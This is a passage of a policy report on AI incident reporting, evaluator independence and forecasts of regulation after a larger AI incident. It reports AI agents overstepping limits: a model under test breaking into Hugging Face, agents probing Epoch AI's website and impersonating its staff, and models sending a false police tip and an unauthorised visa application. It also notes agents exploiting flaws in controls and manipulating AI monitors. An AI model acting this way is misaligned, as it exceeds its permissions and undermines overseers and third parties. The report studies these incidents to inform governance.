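Root-cause analysis means finding out why an event was possible. In the visa case, the immediate cause was that a model submitted the wrong form. An investigator would also want to know why a practice exercise could reach a live government website, and why nobody noticed the May application until late September. If the company only told the model to be more careful with forms, both problems would remain.

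Three of the practices concern notification: coordinating with the affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Hoefer says NIST, NSA and CISA have set up channels for reports of incidents and near misses. Companies should also have a way for outsiders to report incidents to them. Warnings to Cloudflare about its unauthorised certificates, for example, went astray twice.

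METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests because there was too much data for people to review. CyberScoop reports that the agencies caution against relying on AI alone for this monitoring. They also want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. Involving executives this way is easy to adopt but hard for an outsider to check.

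On the scale used for the thirteen earlier requirements, the October practices would score 1 for tools, because developers can record what an agent does more easily than they can review it. They would score 1 for ownership, because three agencies share the work, and 0 for enforcement. Under the forecasting rule, a requirement with these scores has about a 22 per cent chance of lasting.

There is some reason for a higher estimate. The practices build on NIST's existing guides to cybersecurity and incident response, so the agencies did not have to invent everything in the three months after July. NIST had also held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, with more than 400 participants. Its November report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists an update of NIST's general guide to incident response among the next steps, along with work on collecting evidence, sharing information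 and assigning responsibilities. If the practices become part of that guide, they will have a clearer owner and reach security teams that have never read a document about super intelligence.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

The laws in force in July required little in response to the Hugging Face break-in. California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but GovAI points out that EU rules require no independent investigation and no routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The public learned of the year's incidents from researchers, government testers, AI companies and the companies that agents had breached. Confidential reports may also exist, since California does not publish them, but they would not have warned anyone else.

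GovAI, a research organisation concerned with AI policy, makes seven recommendations to legislators:

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and use inside the company.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
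6. Try out "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how to fix a failure, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would bring the law close to the definitions that the federal agencies published four weeks later. The fourth is especially relevant to the Philadelphia case, where the police had a tip with no name or contact details to link it to Anthropic. If agents carried a reliable mark identifying their operator, a victim could complain without waiting for the operator to find its own mistake.

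Preserving data matters because companies may not discover an incident until months later. Anthropic found the May visa application more than four months after the model sent it. A company that deleted its records after 90 days could not have reconstructed that event. But keeping everything is expensive, and the records may contain customers' private data, so a rule would have to specify which records to keep and for how long.

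Compulsory reports of near misses could overwhelm the people who receive them, just as a low reporting threshold could overwhelm CISA. This is presumably why GovAI reserves investigations for serious cases. The number of reports would also depend on how hard each company looked for near misses. For the first few years, the company that reported the most might have the best monitoring, but politicians or journalists could easily take its high count as a sign of poor safety.

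The third recommendation is probably the most valuable, because a company can be wrong about its own failure, as Microsoft was about its stolen key. It is also the hardest to carry out, because an AI investigator would need the legal powers and protection that the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked, as well as people who understand model training, most of whom work for the companies under investigation.

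### Candour and lawsuits

A useful report records what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers already knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer an analysis that stops before identifying the root cause, or one that nobody writes down.

The worry that candid incident reports will be used in court is plausible, and the emails that came out in the TJX litigation show how internal documents can hurt a company there. But Anthropic, OpenAI, AISI and others all published reports in 2026 without being promised protection. They may have expected the news to come out anyway. Anthropic also filed papers for a public share offering in late October, which makes it riskier for the company to hide an incident but also makes investors' lawyers more likely to scrutinise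 any it discloses. Public reports are a poor test of candour, because outsiders can't see what the lawyers removed.

Aviation protects pilots' reports and crash investigations, but an injured person can still sue over the accident. A similar rule for AI could protect the report while leaving the company liable for what its model did. This would require a new rule, since the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats would hardly cover a false police tip.

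GovAI proposes only a trial of safe harbours. That caution is sensible, because a generous safe harbour could let a company escape the consequences of its negligence by disclosing it before anyone else does.

### Who watches the evaluators

In October, an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, also caused three incidents while testing whether AI agents behave well. Some of the agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, and impersonated Epoch AI staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents did not access any private data.

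Both organisations published accounts the same day. Trajectory Labs admitted, among other things, a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Neely (2026) recounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Epoch AI proposed three minimum standards for anyone who runs such tests: informed consent beforehand, active monitoring during the test and full reporting afterwards.

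The Philadelphia case failed on all three counts. The police had not agreed to take part, nobody caught the tip as the model sent it, and the report came about two months later. Evaluators can control monitoring and reporting. Consent is harder because an evaluator can ask only the owners of systems it expects its agents to touch, and the problems arise when the agents reach other systems. A consent rule would still stop evaluators from knowingly testing agents on somebody's live website without permission.

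Neely argues that the two organisations behaved well because each was certain that the other would publish, not because of any statute. Certificate logs work similarly, since a certificate authority knows that a site's owner can read the log. But this depends on the victim noticing the incident and knowing whom to blame. Epoch AI has many people who study AI agents, while the police department needed Anthropic to tell it what had happened. Neely concedes that two reports are thin evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

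Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that in September leading companies committed to giving outside evaluators far more access, letting them see training, evaluation and deployment much as an employee would. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, so it stands to gain work from this commitment. The paper warns that the commitment may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

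*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, says AI companies should use several evaluation organisations. These evaluators should control what they publish and explain what access they had. The letter also says that no AI company should own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on the findings. These conditions would require more independence than the card industry requires of its assessors.

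The evaluators may not have anything definite to check. Cotra thinks that talk of auditing and verifying is ahead of the science. Companies do not make structured, standard claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Apollo Research proposes that developers make such claims so that evaluators can test them. That could work for a narrow claim, such as "a person reviews every alert within an hour", but no current test comes close to verifying that a model has no hidden aims.

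Critics quoted by CyberScoop object that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on a few small organisations, including METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the two companies don't hire established incident-response firms. Such firms know how to preserve evidence after a break-in but have much less experience working out why a model did something nobody told it to do, so a serious investigation probably needs both kinds of expertise.

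The latest and sharpest criticism of the evaluators' independence is *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 3 December. Bak-Coleman finds that the employment check in AEF-1, the Forum's written standard for independent evaluations, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore assess a company that had just offered them a job at several times their salary. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they are testing, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Evaluators' donors can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

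A few more sentences could close most of these gaps. Bak-Coleman's point about evaluators' need for future access is harder to address, because there is no payment or job to disclose. A contract guaranteeing access to a developer's next several models, whatever the evaluator found in the first, would remove much of the pressure on the evaluator.

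## How a larger AI incident would change evaluation and documentation standards

The Hugging Face break-in, the visa applications and the false police tip injured nobody, and most of the responses to them were voluntary. An incident that killed people would put governments under far more pressure to make such responses compulsory. The earlier histories give some idea of which requirements would come first and which would still matter years later.

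### What counts as a larger incident

For the forecasts below, a larger incident is a single event after 5 December 2026 that meets three conditions:

1. It causes at least ten deaths or at least $1 billion in damage.
2. It results from the actions or output of an AI model, or from the theft of one.
3. The model's developer, a government body or a court publicly names the model within a year.

Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, so any threshold is a choice. A threshold of one death would be too low, because a single fatal driverless car crash would qualify. California's definition of a catastrophic risk starts above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or above $1 billion in damage, but far fewer deaths would probably be enough to start hearings in Congress. A draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress would let the government block a model only if the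 model risked as much harm as California's definition requires, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic pitches Congress on when Washington could block a frontier AI model* (2026), which relays a report by Politico.

The third condition matters because regulators can do little about a model they can't identify.

Model theft is hard to count because the owner still has the model. A theft qualifies as a larger incident if the developer reports a loss of at least $1 billion in its accounts, or if someone uses the stolen copy to do enough harm.

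### Three kinds of incident

An agent might act without instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA give examples beyond hacking, such as an agent that moves physical equipment without authority or makes unapproved payments. If an agent under test at a water company reached the live pumps, politicians would ask why it could reach them. The Hugging Face break-in has already prompted a small reaction of this kind. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a federal bill to cover model containment.

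An incident like this would favour containment rules, log retention and faster reporting, and much of the text for such requirements already exists. The agencies' October practices advise developers to run agents on machines that they use once and discard, to limit network access to an approved list where possible, and to build a way of stopping an agent quickly. They also advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in their controls.

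A criminal might instead use a model that works as its developer intended, perhaps to shut down a group of hospitals. This would mainly be a misuse incident rather than a control incident, and better containment during testing would not have prevented it. Investigators would ask what the developer had learned about the model's hacking ability and why it released the model anyway. Such an incident would therefore strengthen the case for government testing before release, outside evaluation and fuller system cards.

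The theft of a model would do the least to improve evaluation and documentation. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. A national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance. Secure hardware to protect models while they run ranked fourth, and tamper-proof modules to hold them ranked eighth. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, but a government that had just lost a leading model to a foreign intelligence service would probably choose similar priorities. It might also demand signed promises of good security, as the US government did after SolarWinds. System cards could become less informative if officials decided that the details helped thieves.

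### The chance of a larger incident

Published forecasts differ widely, mainly because they use different thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of 16 to 18 per cent by 2031.

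Traders on a prediction market with a much lower damage threshold were more pessimistic. In October 2025, they put the probability for *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, which also counts incidents with 100 deaths, at 25 per cent by the end of 2026, 45 per cent by the end of 2027 and 71 per cent by the end of 2030. If 2026 ends without such an incident, those prices imply about 27 per cent by the end of 2027 and 61 per cent by the end of 2030. In January 2025, the Metaculus forecast for *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* was 80 per cent, with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

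A third set of estimates is hard to reconcile with the first, because it gives a single catastrophic risk a higher probability than the first gives any AI event with 50 deaths. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) puts the highest of these, for dangerous capabilities, at 21.5 per cent over five years. A catastrophe in that study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Much of the difference may come from counting intangible harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

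A reasonable estimate of the probability of the larger incident defined above is 30 per cent by the end of 2028 and 50 per cent by the end of 2030. The threshold of ten deaths makes the incident more likely than the events in the published forecasts, but the requirement to name the model makes it less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute finished its survey before the break-ins of July 2026. Singer and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as models improve.

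Respondents to that survey most often expected a major event to come from cyberattacks or from errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Such an error may not fit any of the three kinds of incident. If an agent follows its instructions and stays within its limits but miscalculates the load on a power grid, it has not caused a control incident under the October definition. The mistake could still kill ten people, and the response might be mostly new engineering rules for power grids.

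### Estimating what would last

A requirement has to pass three tests to become a lasting practice after an incident, so its chance is the product of three probabilities:

P(lasting) = P(mandate) × P(still in force after five years) × P(practice changes)

The first is the chance that, within two years of the incident, a federal law, regulation or order requires the largest American developers to comply. The second assumes that the mandate exists, and the third assumes that it is still in force. As a rough check, the second multiplied by the third should be fairly close to the forecasting rule's 80, 40 or 22 per cent.

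Incident reporting is a convenient example because the earlier histories include several reporting duties. Each step starts with Laplace's rule, (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2), and then adjusts the result.

Seven events in the histories might have led to new duties for private companies: the California payroll breach, ChoicePoint, the domain name flaw, DigiNotar, Target, SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline. Three of them, the payroll breach, ChoicePoint and Colonial Pipeline, were followed within two years by new government requirements that bound private companies. Laplace's rule therefore puts the chance of a new mandate after a similar event at (3 + 1) / (7 + 2), or 44 per cent. All three responses included a duty to report, and legislators already have a bill to work from, so 65 per cent seems fairer for this requirement.

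Eight of the thirteen requirements scored earlier were mandates, and six of those fully survived. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that a new mandate would stay in force is (6 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 70 per cent. The estimate here is slightly higher, at 75 per cent, because the Transportation Security Administration kept the duty to report when it rewrote its pipeline rules.

Four of the six standards that survived (certificate logs, chip cards, C2 and federal DNSSEC) met the full test for a lasting practice. Laplace's rule of succession therefore puts the chance that a surviving AI standard would change practice at (4 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 63 per cent. Breach notices, which most resemble AI incident reports, did not meet the test, so 55 per cent is more realistic.

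The unadjusted figures give a 19 per cent chance of a lasting practice, and the adjusted ones give 27 per cent. The adjusted second and third steps multiply to 41 per cent, close to the rule's 40, but both figures come from the same thirteen requirements, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The first step is also sensitive to the choice of events. Before adjustment, one more event that led to a mandate would raise it to 50 per cent, and one more that did not would lower it to 40.

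The table applies the same method to seven candidates. The scores for tools, owner and enforcement assume that a federal mandate resembles current proposals. *Paperwork* is the chance that the mandate exists and survives but changes little.

| Candidate | Tools, owner, enforcement | Rule's chance | Mandate | In force after five years | Practice changes | Lasting | Paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
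| Incident reporting | 2, 1, 1 | 40% | 65% | 75% | 55% | 27% | 22% |
| Log retention | 2, 1, 1 | 40% | 50% | 80% | 65% | 26% | 14% |
| Fuller system cards | 2, 1, 1 | 40% | 55% | 80% | 40% | 18% | 26% |
| Rules for running evaluations safely | 1, 1, 1 | 22% | 45% | 75% | 45% | 15% | 19% |
| Government testing before release | 1, 2, 1 | 22% | 40% | 60% | 50% | 12% | 12% |
| Outside evaluation | 1, 1, 1 | 22% | 35% | 65% | 35% | 8% | 15% |
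| Signed safety attestations | 1, 1, 1 | 22% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 4% | 16% |

### Fast, lasting or paperwork

Incident reporting would probably become compulsory first, because the government already has channels for receiving reports and lawmakers can vote for reporting without understanding how to test a model. The main argument would be over which incidents companies must report. One proposal, described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but keep reporting of near misses voluntary. This would keep the number of reports manageable, but the government would still depend on companies' goodwill to learn about near misses.

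Log retention is less likely to be mandated than reporting, but more likely to change practice once required. A developer with good logs can see what its agent did and defend itself if someone blames the agent unfairly. Software can check that every run left a record and, with hashes like those in certificate logs, that nobody altered it later. Others would want the records too. Hoefer points out that insurers could use a record of real incidents to learn which controls reduce risk, and courts could use it to distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones. If insurers began to ask for logs, developers would have a financial reason to keep them even if no regulator got involved.

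Fuller system cards would also be required quickly. AEI notes that California, New York and Illinois have enacted transparency rules, so Congress could copy a state law and ask for more detail. But system cards are the most likely item in the table to survive only as paperwork. Companies can add fifty pages without running a new test, and nobody would have much reason to repeal a requirement that costs companies so little.

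If signed attestations survive, they are the most likely requirement to be a formality. They would appeal to politicians after a disaster because a chief executive's signature appears to make someone responsible. The attestation required after SolarWinds had the lowest outcome total of the thirteen requirements, and it is even harder to verify that a model is safe than that a build server is secure.

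Legislators in California and New York removed compulsory audits from their AI laws, but a federal bill has revived the idea. Under the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, a federal official would license and supervise independent verification organisations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day. Larger fines would not solve the shortage of good tests. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier security testing second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh for importance. These were priorities for development, which suggests that auditors don't yet have adequate versions of either.

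Government testing could be enforced more strictly than assumed in the table. If a model had to pass a government test before release, a developer that skipped the test could not sell it. In none of the earlier histories was enforcement certain while the tools were poor. Such a rule might force testers to improve their methods, or it might leave developers waiting for a test from which officials learned little. Officials would also be reluctant to delay a popular American model for long over a disputed result.

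The formula underestimates the chance that rules for running evaluations safely will last, because it counts only adoption through a mandate. Port randomisation in the domain name system lasted without a mandate. AISI and Anthropic have already tightened their own evaluations, and every developer has reason to fear that its test agent will cause the next incident. If voluntary adoption is included, the chance that most large developers will still strictly contain their evaluations in five years is closer to 60 per cent.

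### How long each stage would take

The lags in the earlier cases give a rough timetable. The dates below are based on the incident becoming public on 1 June 2027, a date chosen only for illustration.

| Stage | Precedent | Lag | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order under existing powers | Pipeline directive after Colonial | 20 days | June 2027 |
| Remedy that companies adopt themselves | Patch for the domain name flaw | Under 4 months | September 2027 |
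| Federal statute | Reporting law after Colonial | 10 months | April 2028 |
| Technical guidance | NIST's revised framework after SolarWinds | 14 months | August 2028 |
| Form that companies can use | Attestation form after SolarWinds | 39 months | September 2030 |
| General automatic enforcement | Chrome's logging rule after DigiNotar | 83 months | May 2034 |

A new presidential term begins in January 2029, after the guidance but before the form. Officials who had no part in the original response would have to finish it, and they might not want to. No one could apply the five-year test to the form until September 2035.

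The early stages could go faster for AI. NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices about three months after the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Progress slowed after that. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the midterm elections as essentially gone. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

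Several AI policy proposals have already been drafted, and they will be useful after a larger incident because Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs need a text ready when a policy window opens. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. The first proposal considered after an incident could easily be one that the responsible company helped write.

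### Reasons to expect the same pattern in AI

Most AI activity, like most web activity, passes through a few points that could enforce a standard, as Chrome did. Gekker and colleagues note that a few private companies dominate AI development, and few cloud providers can supply enough chips to train or run the largest models. A provider could require developers to supply a signed record of a large model's evaluations, and its software could check for that record in a second. It could refuse to run a model without one, much as a browser refuses a certificate without timestamps.

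Whether a cloud provider would do this depends on who bears the cost. Chrome loses very little by blocking a website, but a cloud provider that turned away a leading AI developer would lose one of its largest customers. Google and Microsoft would also have to check their own models. The chip-card rule suggests a remedy. If a provider had to share liability for harm by any model it ran without a valid record, it would have a financial reason to ask for one. But the record would show only that somebody had evaluated the model, not that the evaluation was any good. The check would also miss models that people download and run on their own machines.

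AI may improve the tools for compliance faster than earlier technologies did. Let's Encrypt automated certificates, and an AI system could similarly compare a company's published safety framework with its internal records, or turn one account of an incident into the different forms that several agencies require. A requirement that scored 1 for tools on the day of an incident might therefore score 2 when it took effect, which would raise its chance under the forecasting rule from 22 per cent to at least 40. But an AI monitor may miss the same things as the agent it monitors, or the agent may be able to manipulate it. The October practices treat testing and securing the monitors as a separate task from monitoring.

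### Reasons to expect a different pattern

Tests of AI models are much less settled than checks on certificates or payment terminals. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) explains why even a successful security standard may be a poor guide for AI. ISO 27001, a widely used standard, governs how an organisation manages information security, whereas an AI standard has to govern what a product does, and the same model can behave differently when it receives an unfamiliar prompt. An AI certification may therefore be accurate when a laboratory issues it and still fail to predict the next incident.

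Wasi and colleagues want a machine-readable label for AI systems, and they cite the SBOM as proof that purchasing rules can bring such a document into wide use. The American precedent is weaker than they suggest, since OMB never required agencies to collect SBOMs. The proposed label would cover bias, energy use and the origin of training data. This information is useful, but it would not have helped Hugging Face anticipate the break-in by a model under test.

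AI develops so quickly that if a usable form takes 39 months to appear, developers will have replaced every model it was designed for. A duty to keep logs can still apply to the new models, because an agent's actions leave records whichever model it uses. A list of required tests will probably be out of date by then, unless one body has the money and authority to revise it several times a year.

National rivalry was also a much smaller obstacle in the earlier cases. A certificate authority could not avoid Chrome's requirements by moving abroad, and no government saw issuing certificates faster than a rival as a matter of national security. AI developers can argue that a delay at home helps foreign competitors. Governments may also prefer to keep serious incidents secret, especially thefts, and that secrecy would prevent other developers from learning from them.

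Rivalry can speed up enforcement, however. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Washington can evidently act as an enforcement point when it sees a threat to national security. An export control is crude, though, and doesn't specify how a developer should run a safer test.

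Changes of government still threaten anything that rests on a memorandum or a voluntary agreement. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to write the federal AI standards centre into law. That would make the centre harder to abolish than the Cyber Safety Review Board was. But a federal law could also weaken existing protections. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act included a clause restricting state law for three years. If Congress suspended California's rules and replaced them with weak federal ones, developers might face less scrutiny than they do now.

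The earlier cases are probably a good guide to reporting and log retention, which deal with ordinary records of events. They are less useful for predicting requirements to evaluate models, because experts still disagree about what a good result would look like.

### Whether industry or the law should lead

Tews argues that industry should lead because threats change within hours, and expects a federal agency to be too slow to run a programme like Anthropic's for sharing information about software flaws. The American law on reporting cyber incidents supports that expectation, since it still has no final rule after more than four years. But Tews does want the government to receive information from companies continuously, turn proven methods into standards and set minimum requirements to prevent the worst outcomes.

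The argument's weakness is its main example. Anthropic's partners were sharing flaws that a model had found in software, and even then they had first asked for confidentiality. After an incident with deaths, a company would have to describe its own mistakes while lawyers prepared claims against it. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an existing arrangement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and worrying capabilities. This gives little reassurance, because it is unclear how the developers use the arrangement, and an agent that acts without instructions doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories.

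*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) argues for a legal duty on AI developers, modelled on rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then investigate, with access to the model, and order all relevant developers to fix the same weakness.

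Suppose the security case states that the model can't help someone without security training find and exploit flaws in realistic software. If an untrained student then uses the model to do this on a practice network, the developer has to report it, even though nobody was harmed. The definition so covers some near misses that SB 53 excludes, and it adapts to each model without new legislation.

It also gives developers a reason to make fewer and vaguer claims, so the agency would need to be able to reject a weak case. Ortega's proposal covers only models that are already public, so it would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing. Ortega wrote the paper at Apollo Research, which could gain work from such a law, but the proposal gives investigative powers to a government agency.

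The reporting duty in the pipeline directives came quickly and lasted, but the detailed technical measures lasted only a year. This suggests that a law passed before a larger AI incident could let an agency demand reports, preserve evidence and investigate, while industry and NIST write the containment and testing methods, which will need frequent revision. Leaving everything to industry would risk another gap like the one the Heartland breach exposed in the card networks' own standard.

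### Forecasts to the end of 2030

These are this report's own judgements as of 5 December 2026, not figures from a published study. The third forecast is void if no larger incident happens by the end of 2030.

| Forecast | Probability | Counts as correct if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A larger incident happens by 31 December 2028 | 30% | One event meets all three conditions; the naming may come up to a year later |
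| 2. A larger incident happens by 31 December 2030 | 50% | As above |
| 3. Within two years of the first larger incident, the US government compels the largest developers to report AI incidents | 65% | A federal law, regulation or order is in effect, with a deadline and a penalty |
| 4. A federal law requiring AI developers to report safety incidents passes by 31 December 2028, with or without a larger incident | 35% | The president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto |
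| 5. The US government publishes a procedure for reporting AI incidents by 30 June 2027 | 55% | The procedure names a recipient and sets a deadline in hours or days |
| 6. Most leading developers contain their riskiest evaluations by 31 December 2028 | 60% | At least three of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI state publicly that these tests block open internet access by default |
| 7. The US, the UK or the EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 31 December 2028 | 35% | An official order delays, limits or forbids the release |
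| 8. California enforces SB 53 against a developer by 31 December 2028 | 30% | The attorney general files a lawsuit or announces a settlement under the law |
| 9. Large developers still have a legal duty to publish transparency reports on 1 January 2031 | 80% | SB 53's duty, or a federal one at least as demanding, is in force |
| 10. The US government requires signed safety attestations from AI developers by 31 December 2028 | 15% | A binding federal rule requires a company officer's signature |

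Forecast 7 resembles a question in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, where the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance by 2028 and 50 per cent by 2030. Forecast 7 is higher because of events after the survey closed. The June export directive did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models, but it showed that the US government was willing to intervene. The EU's AI Office gained its power to restrict models in August.

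Forecast 9 is consistent with the 40 per cent chance given earlier for the publication of system cards under SB 53, because a duty can remain in force for five years without changing what developers do.

The Brier score is a simple way to mark the whole set. It is the average squared difference between each forecast's probability and its outcome, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. If these probabilities are about right, the ten forecasts should score about 0.21, which is only a modest improvement on guessing because most of the probabilities are close to 50 per cent.
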